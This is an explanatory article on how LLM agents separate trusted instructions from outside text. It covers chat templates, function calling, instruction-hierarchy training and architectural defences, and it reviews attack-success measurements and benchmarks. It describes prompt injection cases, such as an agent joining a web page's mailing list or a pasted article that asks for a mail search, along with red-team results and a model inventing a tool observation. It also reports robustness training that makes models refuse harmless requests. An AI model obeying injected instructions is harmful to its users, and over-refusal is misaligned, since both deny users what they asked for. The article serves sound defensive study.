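# Message roles and trust boundaries for external content in LLM agents

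## How an agent reads outside text

An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. The tools may search the web, open a file or run a program. Strangers wrote much of the text they return, and the model receives it in the same input as its instructions and its own earlier words. A trust boundary separates text in that input that the agent may follow as instructions from text it may use only as information. Engineers disagree about what should enforce this boundary: the labels on messages, the design of the model, the surrounding software, or a formal step in which the agent declares that it has finished.

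### The loop and its single sequence

A language model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, builds the model's input and runs its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The harness ends the loop when the model writes to the user without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of calls. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so early tool output stays in the prompt for the rest of the task.

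Before the model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model receives these numbers as one long sequence and predicts what comes next. The chat window shows a back-and-forth exchange for the user's convenience. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson in the company's course on agents, explains that the model processes all the messages again every time, joined into one prompt, because it does not retain the conversation.

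The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) traces the security problem to this arrangement. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the problem as the latest form of an old weakness in computer systems, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

### Thoughts, actions and observations in one text

An influential early design for such agents made no attempt at separation. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wanted a model to reason in words between its actions. In their notation the agent at step *t* has a context

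c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* an action. ReAct adds a new kind of action, the thought, which changes nothing in the outside world. It only lengthens the context: c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought). What the agent has read and what it has told itself therefore end up in the same string. For question answering, the researchers gave Google's PaLM-540B model a handful of handwritten examples and three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer.

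Take an agent with the task of finding a shop's Saturday opening hours on the shop's web page. In the text-only format the complete run might read:

> Question: When is Larkfield Books open on Saturday? Thought: The shop's own page should list its hours. Action: open[Larkfield Books, visit us] Observation: Visit us. Monday to Friday 9 to 6, Saturday 10 to 4, closed Sunday. Thought: The page gives Saturday as 10 to 4. Action: finish[10 to 4]

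In this text, the user wrote the question, the model wrote the thoughts and actions, and the shop wrote the observation, which the harness pasted in. Only ordinary words such as "Thought" and "Observation" separate these parts, and a web page can contain the same words. For example, a birdwatching site might print "Observation:" above every entry.

The ReAct format helped models stay close to the facts. When Yao and colleagues checked a sample of failed answers by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of a model that reasoned without tools and none of ReAct's. They also listed as an advantage that people can easily distinguish the model's own knowledge from outside information. People can do this because they know the harness supplied the observations, but the model has only the pattern of the text to go on. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers fine-tuned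 smaller models to generate whole transcripts, including the observations.

That pattern causes a practical problem. A language model continues text, and the most likely continuation after an action is an observation, so the model may write the observation itself. Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, another lesson in the same course, gives an example. When asked about the weather in London, a Llama 4 model wrote a correct request for the weather tool. Although no tool had run, it then made up an observation of 12°C and partial cloud and presented that as the final answer. The bookshop agent could likewise request the page, make up plausible hours and report them.

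The usual fix is a stop string. The harness has the model's server stop generating when the word "Observation:" appears, then runs the real tool, inserts its result and lets the model resume. This works only if the model produces exactly the expected characters. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a ReAct agent for semiconductor engineers and reports that Mixtral handled the standard prompt correctly, while LLaMA3 models kept generating past the stop word, probably because they split it into tokens differently. The agent's developers wrote a variant of the prompt with the word "Response" and had the harness choose the stop string according to the model.

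Even when the stop string works, nothing marks who wrote the page. In the weather demonstration, the harness appends the tool's output to the model's own unfinished message. When the model resumes, the forecast appears in its input as text it wrote itself.

### Chat templates and reserved tokens

Current chat models use a chat template to mark the boundaries between pieces of text more reliably. The template is a fixed set of rules that turns a list of messages into the single sequence the model reads. Each message has a role, which is a label for who wrote it, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The template marks where each message starts and ends with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary items used only for that purpose.

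OpenAI (2025) documents one such template, Harmony, for its gpt-oss models. A message starts with token 200006, followed by a short header with the role, token 200008, the content, and token 200007 to close. Two other tokens signal the harness to stop generation, one when the model calls a tool and the other when it has finished its answer. These two tokens replace the old stop string and don't depend on how a model spells an English word.

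A reserved token differs from the characters used to write it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that if a user or a tool sends the printed form of a boundary marker, the software splits it into several ordinary tokens and never produces the reserved one. Only the template can insert the reserved token. In principle, a model can therefore always work out who wrote a passage by looking back to the most recent reserved token and reading the role beside it.

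The scheme determines what the sequence contains, but the model learns in training what the roles mean and can apply them imperfectly. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model is still a program that continues a sequence of tokens. Two chat models built from the same base model can use different markers, and each does much worse with the other's. If the harness leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue writing the user's message.

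Function calling is an interface in which the model requests a tool through a structured call and gets the output back as a separate, labelled item. With this interface, the bookshop run divides as follows.

| Piece of text | In ReAct's single text | As separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| The question about Saturday | Follows the word "Question" | A user message |
| The plan to check the shop's page | Follows the word "Thought" | An assistant message on a channel kept for reasoning |
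| The request to open the page | Follows the word "Action" | An assistant message that names the tool and ends in a reserved token |
| The shop's own words | Follow the word "Observation" | A tool message that names the tool they came from |
| "10 to 4" | Sits inside a finish action | An assistant message for the user, with no further tool call |

The shop's text is now in its own message. The table also shows a change in how the run ends. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a test of agents that use external tools, runs models in both formats. Its ReAct transcripts end with an explicit final answer, while a tool-calling run ends when the model answers without requesting another tool.

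### Three ways to misread a tool result

Suppose the Larkfield page also invites every visitor to join a mailing list, and the agent fills in the form even though the user asked only for opening hours. The agent has obeyed an instruction it found in a tool result.

Suppose instead that the page is out of date. It says the shop closes at 4 on Saturdays, but the shop now closes at 2. The agent believes the page and reports the wrong time. It correctly treated the page as information, and knowing exactly who wrote each piece of text would not have prevented the error. Checking a second source might have.

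In the last case, the agent mistakes outside words for its own reasoning. The shop's page contains the sentence "We have checked these hours against the notice on the door." The agent had planned to compare the page with a map listing, but when it reads back over its context, it takes that sentence for a record of its own work, skips the comparison and finishes. If the page has a question-and-answer section, the agent can also mistake the shop's reply for a conclusion it has already reached.

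Prompt injection is text from an outside source that gets a model to follow instructions its user or operator never gave. The mailing list fits this definition, but the stale opening hours don't, because the agent followed only the user's instruction. CAISI calls the hostile version agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent is likely to read. Edelman and colleagues define prompt injection somewhat more broadly, as malicious outside inputs that make a model act in ways its user or designers did not intend. A false claim planted to trigger a purchase could arguably qualify under their definition, but an honest mistake on a web page qualifies under neither.

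Mistaken authorship is harder to classify. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count it as prompt injection, which they define as low-privilege content usurping the authority of a higher-privilege role. A model's own reasoning is such a role, because the model is supposed to trust it and act on it. They call the underlying fault role confusion, meaning that the model treats text as though it came from a source other than the true one. Under the narrower definition, the sentence about the notice on the door is role confusion but not prompt injection, because it contains no instruction. Ye and colleagues also argue that models obey planted commands largely because they mistake them for the user's words. If they are right, obedience and mistaken authorship are often the same fault, and a model that reliably tracked sources would commit far less of either,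 though it would still report the wrong closing time.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure an agent's resistance to prompt injection by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the injected instructions. This rate depends at least as much on the test method as on the model.

An attacker's effort can raise the success rate several times over. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of trials. A red team, testers who play the attacker, then developed attacks for that particular model, and the strongest succeeded in 81% of trials on tasks the team had not used to develop it. Across five injected tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. Rates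 varied widely between the tasks, and some with a low rate, such as stealing large amounts of data, would do the most damage.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. Their examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, but the same calculation applies to attacks through outside text. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. They chose 392 because a published comparison had credited one method with its best result out of 392 samples and a rival method with the result of a single sample.

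Whoever or whatever judges success adds errors of its own. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR for the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because its balance of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

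Models differ in how often they follow injected text, but a low rate can mean that the agent did not read far enough to meet it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran two models through the same 20 scenarios. When the injected text was in the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini followed it in 12 scenarios (60%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Haiku's zero came partly from resistance and partly from calling fewer tools, so that it sometimes never met the text. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 20% when the text was in the second tool result, mostly because the agent had finished before reaching it. With 20 trials per condition, these rates are imprecise, and the true value of the 60% rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

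Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report the largest of these tests, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates divide successes by all attempts, including the many drafts that participants tried but never submitted for judging. The choice of denominator makes a large difference, since the competition's 8,648 successes were 3% of attempts but 13% of submissions. In most scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden from the user, which made success harder, but attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made it easier. Participants also spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios.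 Gemini's 8.5% is therefore not evidence that it is safer than the older Claude model that CAISI's red team attacked successfully 81% of the time.

### Four views of where the boundary belongs

One view is that trained message roles should set the boundary, with outside text arriving as a labelled tool result and the model trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources in which tool results come last. A second is that the model's design should carry the source of every token through the computation, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from markers in the text. A third is that the surrounding software should limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, however the model interprets that text. The last is that agents should have an explicit final-answer or stop step, so that an agent finishes only by a deliberate act and nobody can mistake a passage it has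 read for its answer.

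## The case for separate tool messages and a trained ranking of sources

Proponents of using trained message roles to set the trust boundary think that function-calling interfaces already supply most of what it needs. Ordinary software puts each tool's output in a separate message, and it does this the same way every time. The model learned to rank sources from examples, and that ranking can fail.

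### One function call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps. For the bookshop agent they run as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the user's question and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal specification of the arguments it accepts. The bookshop agent might have a single tool that opens a page and takes one argument, a web address.
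2. The model returns a structured call instead of an answer. The call contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier.
3. The harness runs the tool, and can first check the address, ask the user or decline.
4. The harness sends a second request with the conversation so far and a new item that holds the page's text and the same identifier. A model may request several pages in one turn, and the identifiers show which text belongs to which request.
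5. The model answers the user or requests another tool, in which case the cycle repeats.

An optional strict mode makes the model's calls match the schema reliably, so the harness no longer has to extract an action from free text as it did with ReAct. Strict mode doesn't apply to the tool's result, which the guide says is typically a string in whatever format the developer chooses, and "the model will interpret that string as needed." In the guide's examples, the result item has fields for its type, the identifier and the output, but none for who wrote the string or whether the agent may take instructions from it.

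The guide also mentions that OpenAI's software inserts tool definitions into the system message. Whoever writes a tool's description is therefore writing in the most trusted part of the prompt. This is harmless if the developer wrote the tool, but riskier if the developer installed someone else's.

### What the label settles and what it doesn't

According to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the application always sets the role of a message, while the model generates the content and signals whether its turn is over (OpenAI, 2025). A paragraph on the shop's page therefore arrives in a tool item even if the page prints the word "assistant" above it.

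The label, though, records where the application put a piece of text, which is not necessarily who wrote it. Developers may send the model any sequence of messages, including assistant messages that it never produced. The tool label identifies the program that returned the text, not its author, so a search tool returns the shop's page and a competitor's page under the same label. When a user pastes a web page into a question, a stranger's words get the user label. Microsoft warns in its security advice for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that an attacker who can alter saved conversations can change a message's role and so raise the trust it gets.

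Microsoft's advice also includes a short table of trust by role, in which only system messages are trusted and user, assistant and tool messages are all untrusted. Even the arguments in a model's tool call should be treated with the same suspicion as input from a web form. This makes sense for a programmer deciding what to validate, but the model needs a finer ranking, because an agent that trusted its user no more than a random web page would not act on the user's requests.

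### Where each provider puts the result

Providers follow the same five steps but put the tool's output in different places. OpenAI has two formats. In the older one, the harness adds a message with the role "tool". In the newer one, it adds a function-call output, which is a separate kind of item. GPT-6 Astra accepts tool calls only through the newer interface.

Anthropic's interface has no tool role, so the harness returns a tool's output inside a user message, as a tool-result block with the identifier of the call it answers. Google's Gemini interface also has a dedicated part for a function's response, which the harness can send in a turn with the user role. The template for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 puts tool results between a pair of tags inside a user turn.

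An outside developer can learn little from a closed model's request format about what the model reads, because the provider's servers turn the request into tokens and could mark a tool-result block however they like. With Qwen 3, the developer can see that the nearest role label before the shop's words is "user", so the model has to learn from the tags that the user didn't write the text between them. To test whether this kind of arrangement makes a model more likely to follow instructions in outside text, researchers have sent the same text through different channels.

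### From a warning to a training method

OpenAI launched function calling for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in June 2023. Simon Willison, a programmer who had been writing about prompt injection since the previous year, wrote in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* that it was in effect the ReAct pattern, with models fine-tuned to carry it out. He also noticed that OpenAI acknowledged prompt injection without using the name. The announcement mentioned a proof of concept in which untrusted data in a tool's output directed the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

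An agent that browses the web cannot follow the first half of that advice. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make the model itself handle untrusted output. They blamed prompt injection on language models' lack of privilege levels for instructions, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. They ranked system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs.

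A lower-ranked instruction can be aligned or misaligned with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned and the bot should comply. Misaligned instructions include direct contradictions and unrelated requests, such as asking the car bot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction when possible and otherwise refuse.

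Wallace and colleagues built the training data for aligned and misaligned instructions in opposite ways. For aligned instructions, they had a model split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into its parts. They placed these parts at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to respond as if the whole request were in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

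Tasks such as translation and summarising needed a variant of the training method. The researchers argued that no instruction inside the text can be aligned in these tasks, because a summariser should summarise whatever it gets. They generated model answers with an extra system message that explained this, and discarded those in which the model had followed the planted instruction anyway. They then trained the model on the rest without the extra message, so that it learned to behave as though the message were always there.

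For web content, they simplified further and assumed that every instruction in a search result is misaligned. They planted instructions in existing browsing examples and trained the model to produce the original answer. They knew this was crude. Their paper includes an example of an aligned instruction on a website, a link labelled with the score the user asked about, and warns that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would be much less useful.

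Wallace and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on every main evaluation, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had kept out of training, including jailbreaks and instructions returned by tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in a system message worked far less well than training on it. The trained model refused more requests than the baseline on two sets of harmless requests written to resemble attacks. They expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

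### Reinforcement learning on conflicts

Two years later another group at OpenAI replaced the fixed examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, first give the ranking a formal definition. The order is now system, developer, user, tool, with the developer being whoever builds the application. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set of responses that the *i*-th source would accept, counting from the top. Then

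B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that intersection contains at least one response, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

Each source narrows the choice that the sources above it have left open, and a source whose demands would leave nothing is skipped.

Read literally, this definition requires the agent to follow some instructions in tool results. The Larkfield page includes an invitation to join its mailing list. Filling in the form is compatible with giving the opening hours, so the intersection isn't empty, and under the formula the agent would do both. A ranking only settles conflicts. Keeping the agent off the mailing list requires a stronger rule, that a tool result has no power to instruct at all. Wallace and colleagues had in effect trained this rule by treating every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

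The training tasks are deliberately simple. A higher-ranked message sets a rule that a few lines of Python can check, for example that the answer must be valid JSON or must not reveal a PIN. An attacker model then writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model in training break the rule. The attacks target the current version of that model, so they get harder as it improves. Because the rule is easy to follow, a failure nearly always means the model followed the lower-ranked message instead. Grading with code also gives the model less opportunity to collect reward by fooling a judge.

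One group of tasks penalizes refusals of lower-ranked requests that look forbidden but are harmless, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%. A model can evidently get a very good robustness score by refusing too often.

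They trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Fixed set of prompt injections against agents (internal) | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe responses, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
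| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The row on human attackers is the most informative, since fixed attacks overstate the robustness of a model that has trained against similar ones. The attackers were 127 paid workers who could refine their attempts and who shared a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given kind of task. They made about 33 attempts per task on the original model and 52 on the trained one, and the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. But they were attacking the training tasks' rules about PINs and forbidden words, not an agent that reads web pages. The evidence for tool results comes from the fixed set, where the trained model got everything right, and the public test, where it gained three points.

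Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against a frozen copy of the improved model. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. A second model that checked the answers slowed the climb. In the trial with human attackers, this kind of monitor further reduced the share of broken tasks, to 7.1%.

### The published rules on tool output

OpenAI's Model Spec contains the stronger rule. It lists five levels of authority, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines. Below these is a "No Authority" category, which holds assistant messages, tool messages and any quoted or untrusted text in other messages. The model should treat instructions in this category as information rather than follow them. Wallace and colleagues had ranked the model's own outputs above tool outputs, but the Model Spec gives neither any authority. An agent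 that mistook the shop's sentence for its own earlier words would therefore have no added reason to obey it, though it might still treat it as true.

OpenAI also separates the trust boundary from the message role. Text in quotation marks, JSON or a file attachment has no authority even in a user message, and OpenAI wants the model to guess where pasted material begins if the user hasn't marked it. In one example, a user asks for a summary and pastes an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's mail. The assistant should draft the summary and ask whether the user meant the last line.

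All of this is only the default, because a user can implicitly delegate authority to outside text. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow relevant comments in the code and the project's AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents. OpenAI says the model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. In other cases, it should make its best guess and prominently tell the user that it did. It should also trust an AGENTS.md file in the working folder more than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and give no trust to a random web page.

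OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The company revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects, such as relationships with teenagers and false premises.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic distinguishes the parties Claude acts for from everything else in a conversation, including documents, search results and tool outputs, and tells Claude to treat any instructions in that other material as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account and then do what the user would want. The two companies have much the same rule, and both leave the model to judge how to apply it.

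### Why its supporters prefer this boundary

Much of the appeal is practical. Developers already send tool output in labelled items, so when a provider improves the ranking, every application built on the model improves without a redesign. The trained GPT-5-Mini resisted prompt injection better without any change to the system message.

A boundary that stopped all outside text from influencing an agent's actions would also stop a coding agent from following the project's instructions in AGENTS.md, or an assistant from acting on an email that its user had asked it to deal with. Which instructions the user wants followed depends on the task, the tool and the file. A model can take these into account, while a fixed rule in the harness mostly can't. Supporters therefore regard the model's judgement as the point of the design. Opponents object that attackers target this judgement, and I think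 neither side is wrong.

Finally, training has made models follow the ranking better, even on tasks they were not trained on. Guo and colleagues found the same with safety policies, where a model that gives more weight to its system message also keeps better to a policy written there. Training also made some cruder defences less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text helped the original GPT-5-Mini and only slightly reduced its ability. Basic add-ons of this kind reduced the trained model's ability more and added little robustness, and some made it worse.

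### How often models keep to the ranking

Independent tests have found worse results. *IHEval* (2025) has nine tasks in which instructions from different levels agree or conflict, and a program scores every answer. Mainstream models had trouble recognising which instruction had priority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that six leading models could not consistently prioritise system instructions over user instructions, even in simple conflicts about formatting. The models favoured certain kinds of constraint regardless of which message contained them. Better prompts and fine-tuning helped modestly, and Geng and colleagues concluded that the solution was to change the models' architecture.

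Neither study provides much evidence about how agents behave in use. *Control Illusion* has no tool results, and those in *IHEval* answer tool calls that the researchers wrote in advance. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, lets models choose their own calls in many of its scenarios, with simulated tools that keep track of what has happened. It ran 32 model configurations five times each through 2,323 conflicts and 365 controls without a conflict. Overall compliance with the ranking ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user over a tool result in 69.6%, and models that did well on the first did not always do well on the second.

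Part of the gap between those averages may arise because the two halves of the benchmark test partly different requirements. McCauley and colleagues count following an instruction in a tool result as a violation even when the model could do so and still complete the user's task. The formal ranking and the no-authority rule disagree on this situation, which is the mailing-list case. A model that had learned only to settle conflicts would lose points here.

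Models did worse at protecting the form of the answer and the user's task than at protecting private information or refusing unauthorised tool actions, so the 69.6% figure also does not mean that outsiders took control of the agent in the remaining 30%. Several models were more easily led to change the language or facts of a reply than to make a forbidden tool call. A reply in the wrong language is a nuisance, but changed facts are more serious because the user gets a false report that no permission check on tool calls would have caught.

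Scenarios had no system-level warning about tool output, a short one, or a detailed one. The stricter wording protected some models but not others, and its effect also depended on how the tool result presented the instruction.

The newest of these studies, *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026), covers 14 open-weight models and nearly 1.9 million replies to scenarios in which several sources make incompatible but harmless demands, such as different naming styles for the same field. In every Qwen model, a policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with a later line. In the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model acted. Supporters of training would predict this result, but the model families differ in many other ways, and gpt-oss always reasoned at length before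 it answered.

Two other findings count against this view. When Laddha and colleagues attached explicit priority numbers to the instructions, no model reached 95% compliance in its usable replies, even with only two priority levels. And when two sources conflicted, a search for typical phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one source mentioned the conflict or hedged. The Model Spec's approach depends on the model speaking up when it isn't sure whose instruction to follow, but these models, including gpt-oss, almost never did.

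Defenders can answer that the early benchmarks tested models that predate the recent training, and that an average over 32 configurations is weak evidence of how well the best ones perform. The top score of 97.8% shows that a model can follow the ranking nearly all the time on fixed tests. Defenders have also not claimed that the ranking is enough by itself. Wallace and colleagues described it as a complement to safeguards in the surrounding software, such as asking the user to approve certain actions, and Guo and colleagues got their lowest attack rate by adding a monitor.

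OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through pretexts and false context, more than blunt attempts to override the prompt. Hierarchy training teaches a model which instructions to disregard, but a false pretext, like the bookshop's outdated hours, may contain no instructions.

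## The case for building the separation into the model

Chat templates put a message's role label at its beginning. If the message contains a long web page, thousands of tokens may separate that label from the sentence the model is processing, and the sentence has the same tokens it would have in a user's request. Some researchers therefore want to mark every token with its source, so that the model's numerical representation of external text differs from that of the user's text.

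### Why a label may be too weak

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, object to delimiters because only a few tokens in a prompt carry information about priority, and this signal probably fades in long inputs, for example when a model summarises a novel. They also object that attackers can discover the delimiters and exploit them.

Both complaints come from the way a model takes in text. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding, which it then transforms in a series of layers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, point out that the table has only one embedding per token, which doesn't indicate whether the token belongs to an instruction to follow or to data to process. The model has to learn to infer this from context. Ordinary computers instead separate memory that holds programs from memory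 that holds data, which blocks some classic attacks.

### Fine-tuning on separate fields

The mildest remedy leaves the model's design alone. StruQ, a training method from 2024, puts the instruction and the outside data in separate fields, plants an unrelated instruction in the data and trains the model to answer as if it weren't there. If x is the whole input and y_good the answer to the real instruction, training minimises

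L = −log p(y_good | x).

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, two of whom had worked on StruQ, think this formula asks for too little. It rewards the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. In a classifier with a handful of categories, raising the probability of one lowers the others, but a language model has countless possible answers. SecAlign adds y_bad, the answer to the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer y_good over it:

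L = −log σ( β log [p(y_good | x) / p_0(y_good | x)] − β log [p(y_bad | x) / p_0(y_bad | x)] ).

Here p_0 is the model before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a shift counts. The loss falls when the model makes the good answer more likely than it was before training, or the bad one less likely.

Across five models, handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. When a program with full access to the model optimised the attacks, they succeeded more than half the time against StruQ, but in most cases less than 10% of the time against SecAlign. SecAlign's training had included only simple attacks. Chen and colleagues found no loss of usefulness.

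That last finding did not hold in larger tests. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B this way and tested it on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. SecAlign's training had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. In one task, a user asked the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned nothing.

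Meta-SecAlign makes two changes to SecAlign's training data. It plants about half of the instructions at the beginning of the data, and it has the model itself write y_good and y_bad before training, where SecAlign used answers from an older model. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was present, compared with 15.5% with either change alone and 59.8% for the undefended model. The training must therefore also have affected how the model handles tool tasks in general. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

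### What fine-tuned models learn instead

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that shortcuts like this one are common and that the usual tests don't reveal them. In those tests, as in the training data, the hostile text is always in the less trusted message, so a model that only recognises hostile wording will score as well as one that tracks which role the text comes from.

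To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. The system message told a bot to refuse certain requests, and an extra sentence lifted the restriction. The model was supposed to refuse if that sentence came from the user, but was allowed to comply if it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it was in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. The training had therefore made the model less sensitive to the source. The test had only 50 prompts, and the researchers had to rebuild the training data from a published description.

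The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, trained on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for an instruction. For example, a system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text would be "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical", and a model that speculates about immortality has treated data as an instruction. The examples contained no attacks, so the model couldn't memorise any.

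The trained model resisted many attacks, but it still obeyed a user's request to check grammar, a kind of task that had often appeared in system messages during training. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the answers hardly changed. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. The success rate of attacks meant to extract the system message fell from 67% after the first round of training to 4%.

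The retrained model still depended on position. It resisted every attack of one type when its key instruction came at the very start of the prompt, but less than half when a few general sentences, such as a reminder that it is an AI assistant, came first. Changing only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens weakened it in the same way. The model was treating the text nearest the start as privileged and everything later as equal. In a long agent run, the user's question and the shop's web page both lie far from the start, so such a model would give them much the same authority.

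More examples with padding in front reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues expect any training set to produce new shortcuts. They prefer to strengthen the cue that never misleads. Their method leaves a gap in the position numbers between messages. If one message ends at position k, the next starts at

k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1. With a gap d of 512, a user message that would have begun at position 9 begins at 521. The order within each message stays the same, and every token in the later message carries the shift.

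On the original training data, the gap reduced successful extraction attacks from 67% to 38% for Llama and from 30% to 8% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Successful attempts to hijack the task fell much less, from 67% to 63% for Llama and from 63% to 50% for Gemma, and one set of attacks on Llama succeeded slightly more often than before. The swapped examples had therefore helped Llama more than the gap did. But the gap also helped after retraining on those examples, when dependence on position was the remaining weakness, while better-trained boundary markers achieved almost nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that a label at the start of a message is a weak cue, at least for models of this size.

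### A source vector on every token

Wu and colleagues write the source into the embedding itself. They borrowed the idea from BERT, an older language model that marked which of two passages each token belonged to. Their model has four source vectors, for system text, user text, outside data and its own output, and learns them during fine-tuning. The input for token m is

e_m = E_token[x_m] + E_segment[h_m],

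where x_m is the token and h_m, a number from 0 to 3, is its source. The harness supplies h_m, so nothing a stranger writes on a page can change it.

Panickssery and Ackerman (2025), in *Role embeddings: making authorship more salient to LLMs*, tried a similar vector for user and assistant text, and also a stronger version that renews the mark at nearly every layer. If h is the model's internal vector for a token, r the unit vector for the token's true role and q the one for the other role, the layer passes on

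h′ = h − (h·r)r − (h·q)q + γ‖h‖r.

This removes any component the vector already had along either role's direction, then adds the true role's direction at a fixed strength γ relative to the vector's length, with γ set to 0.5.

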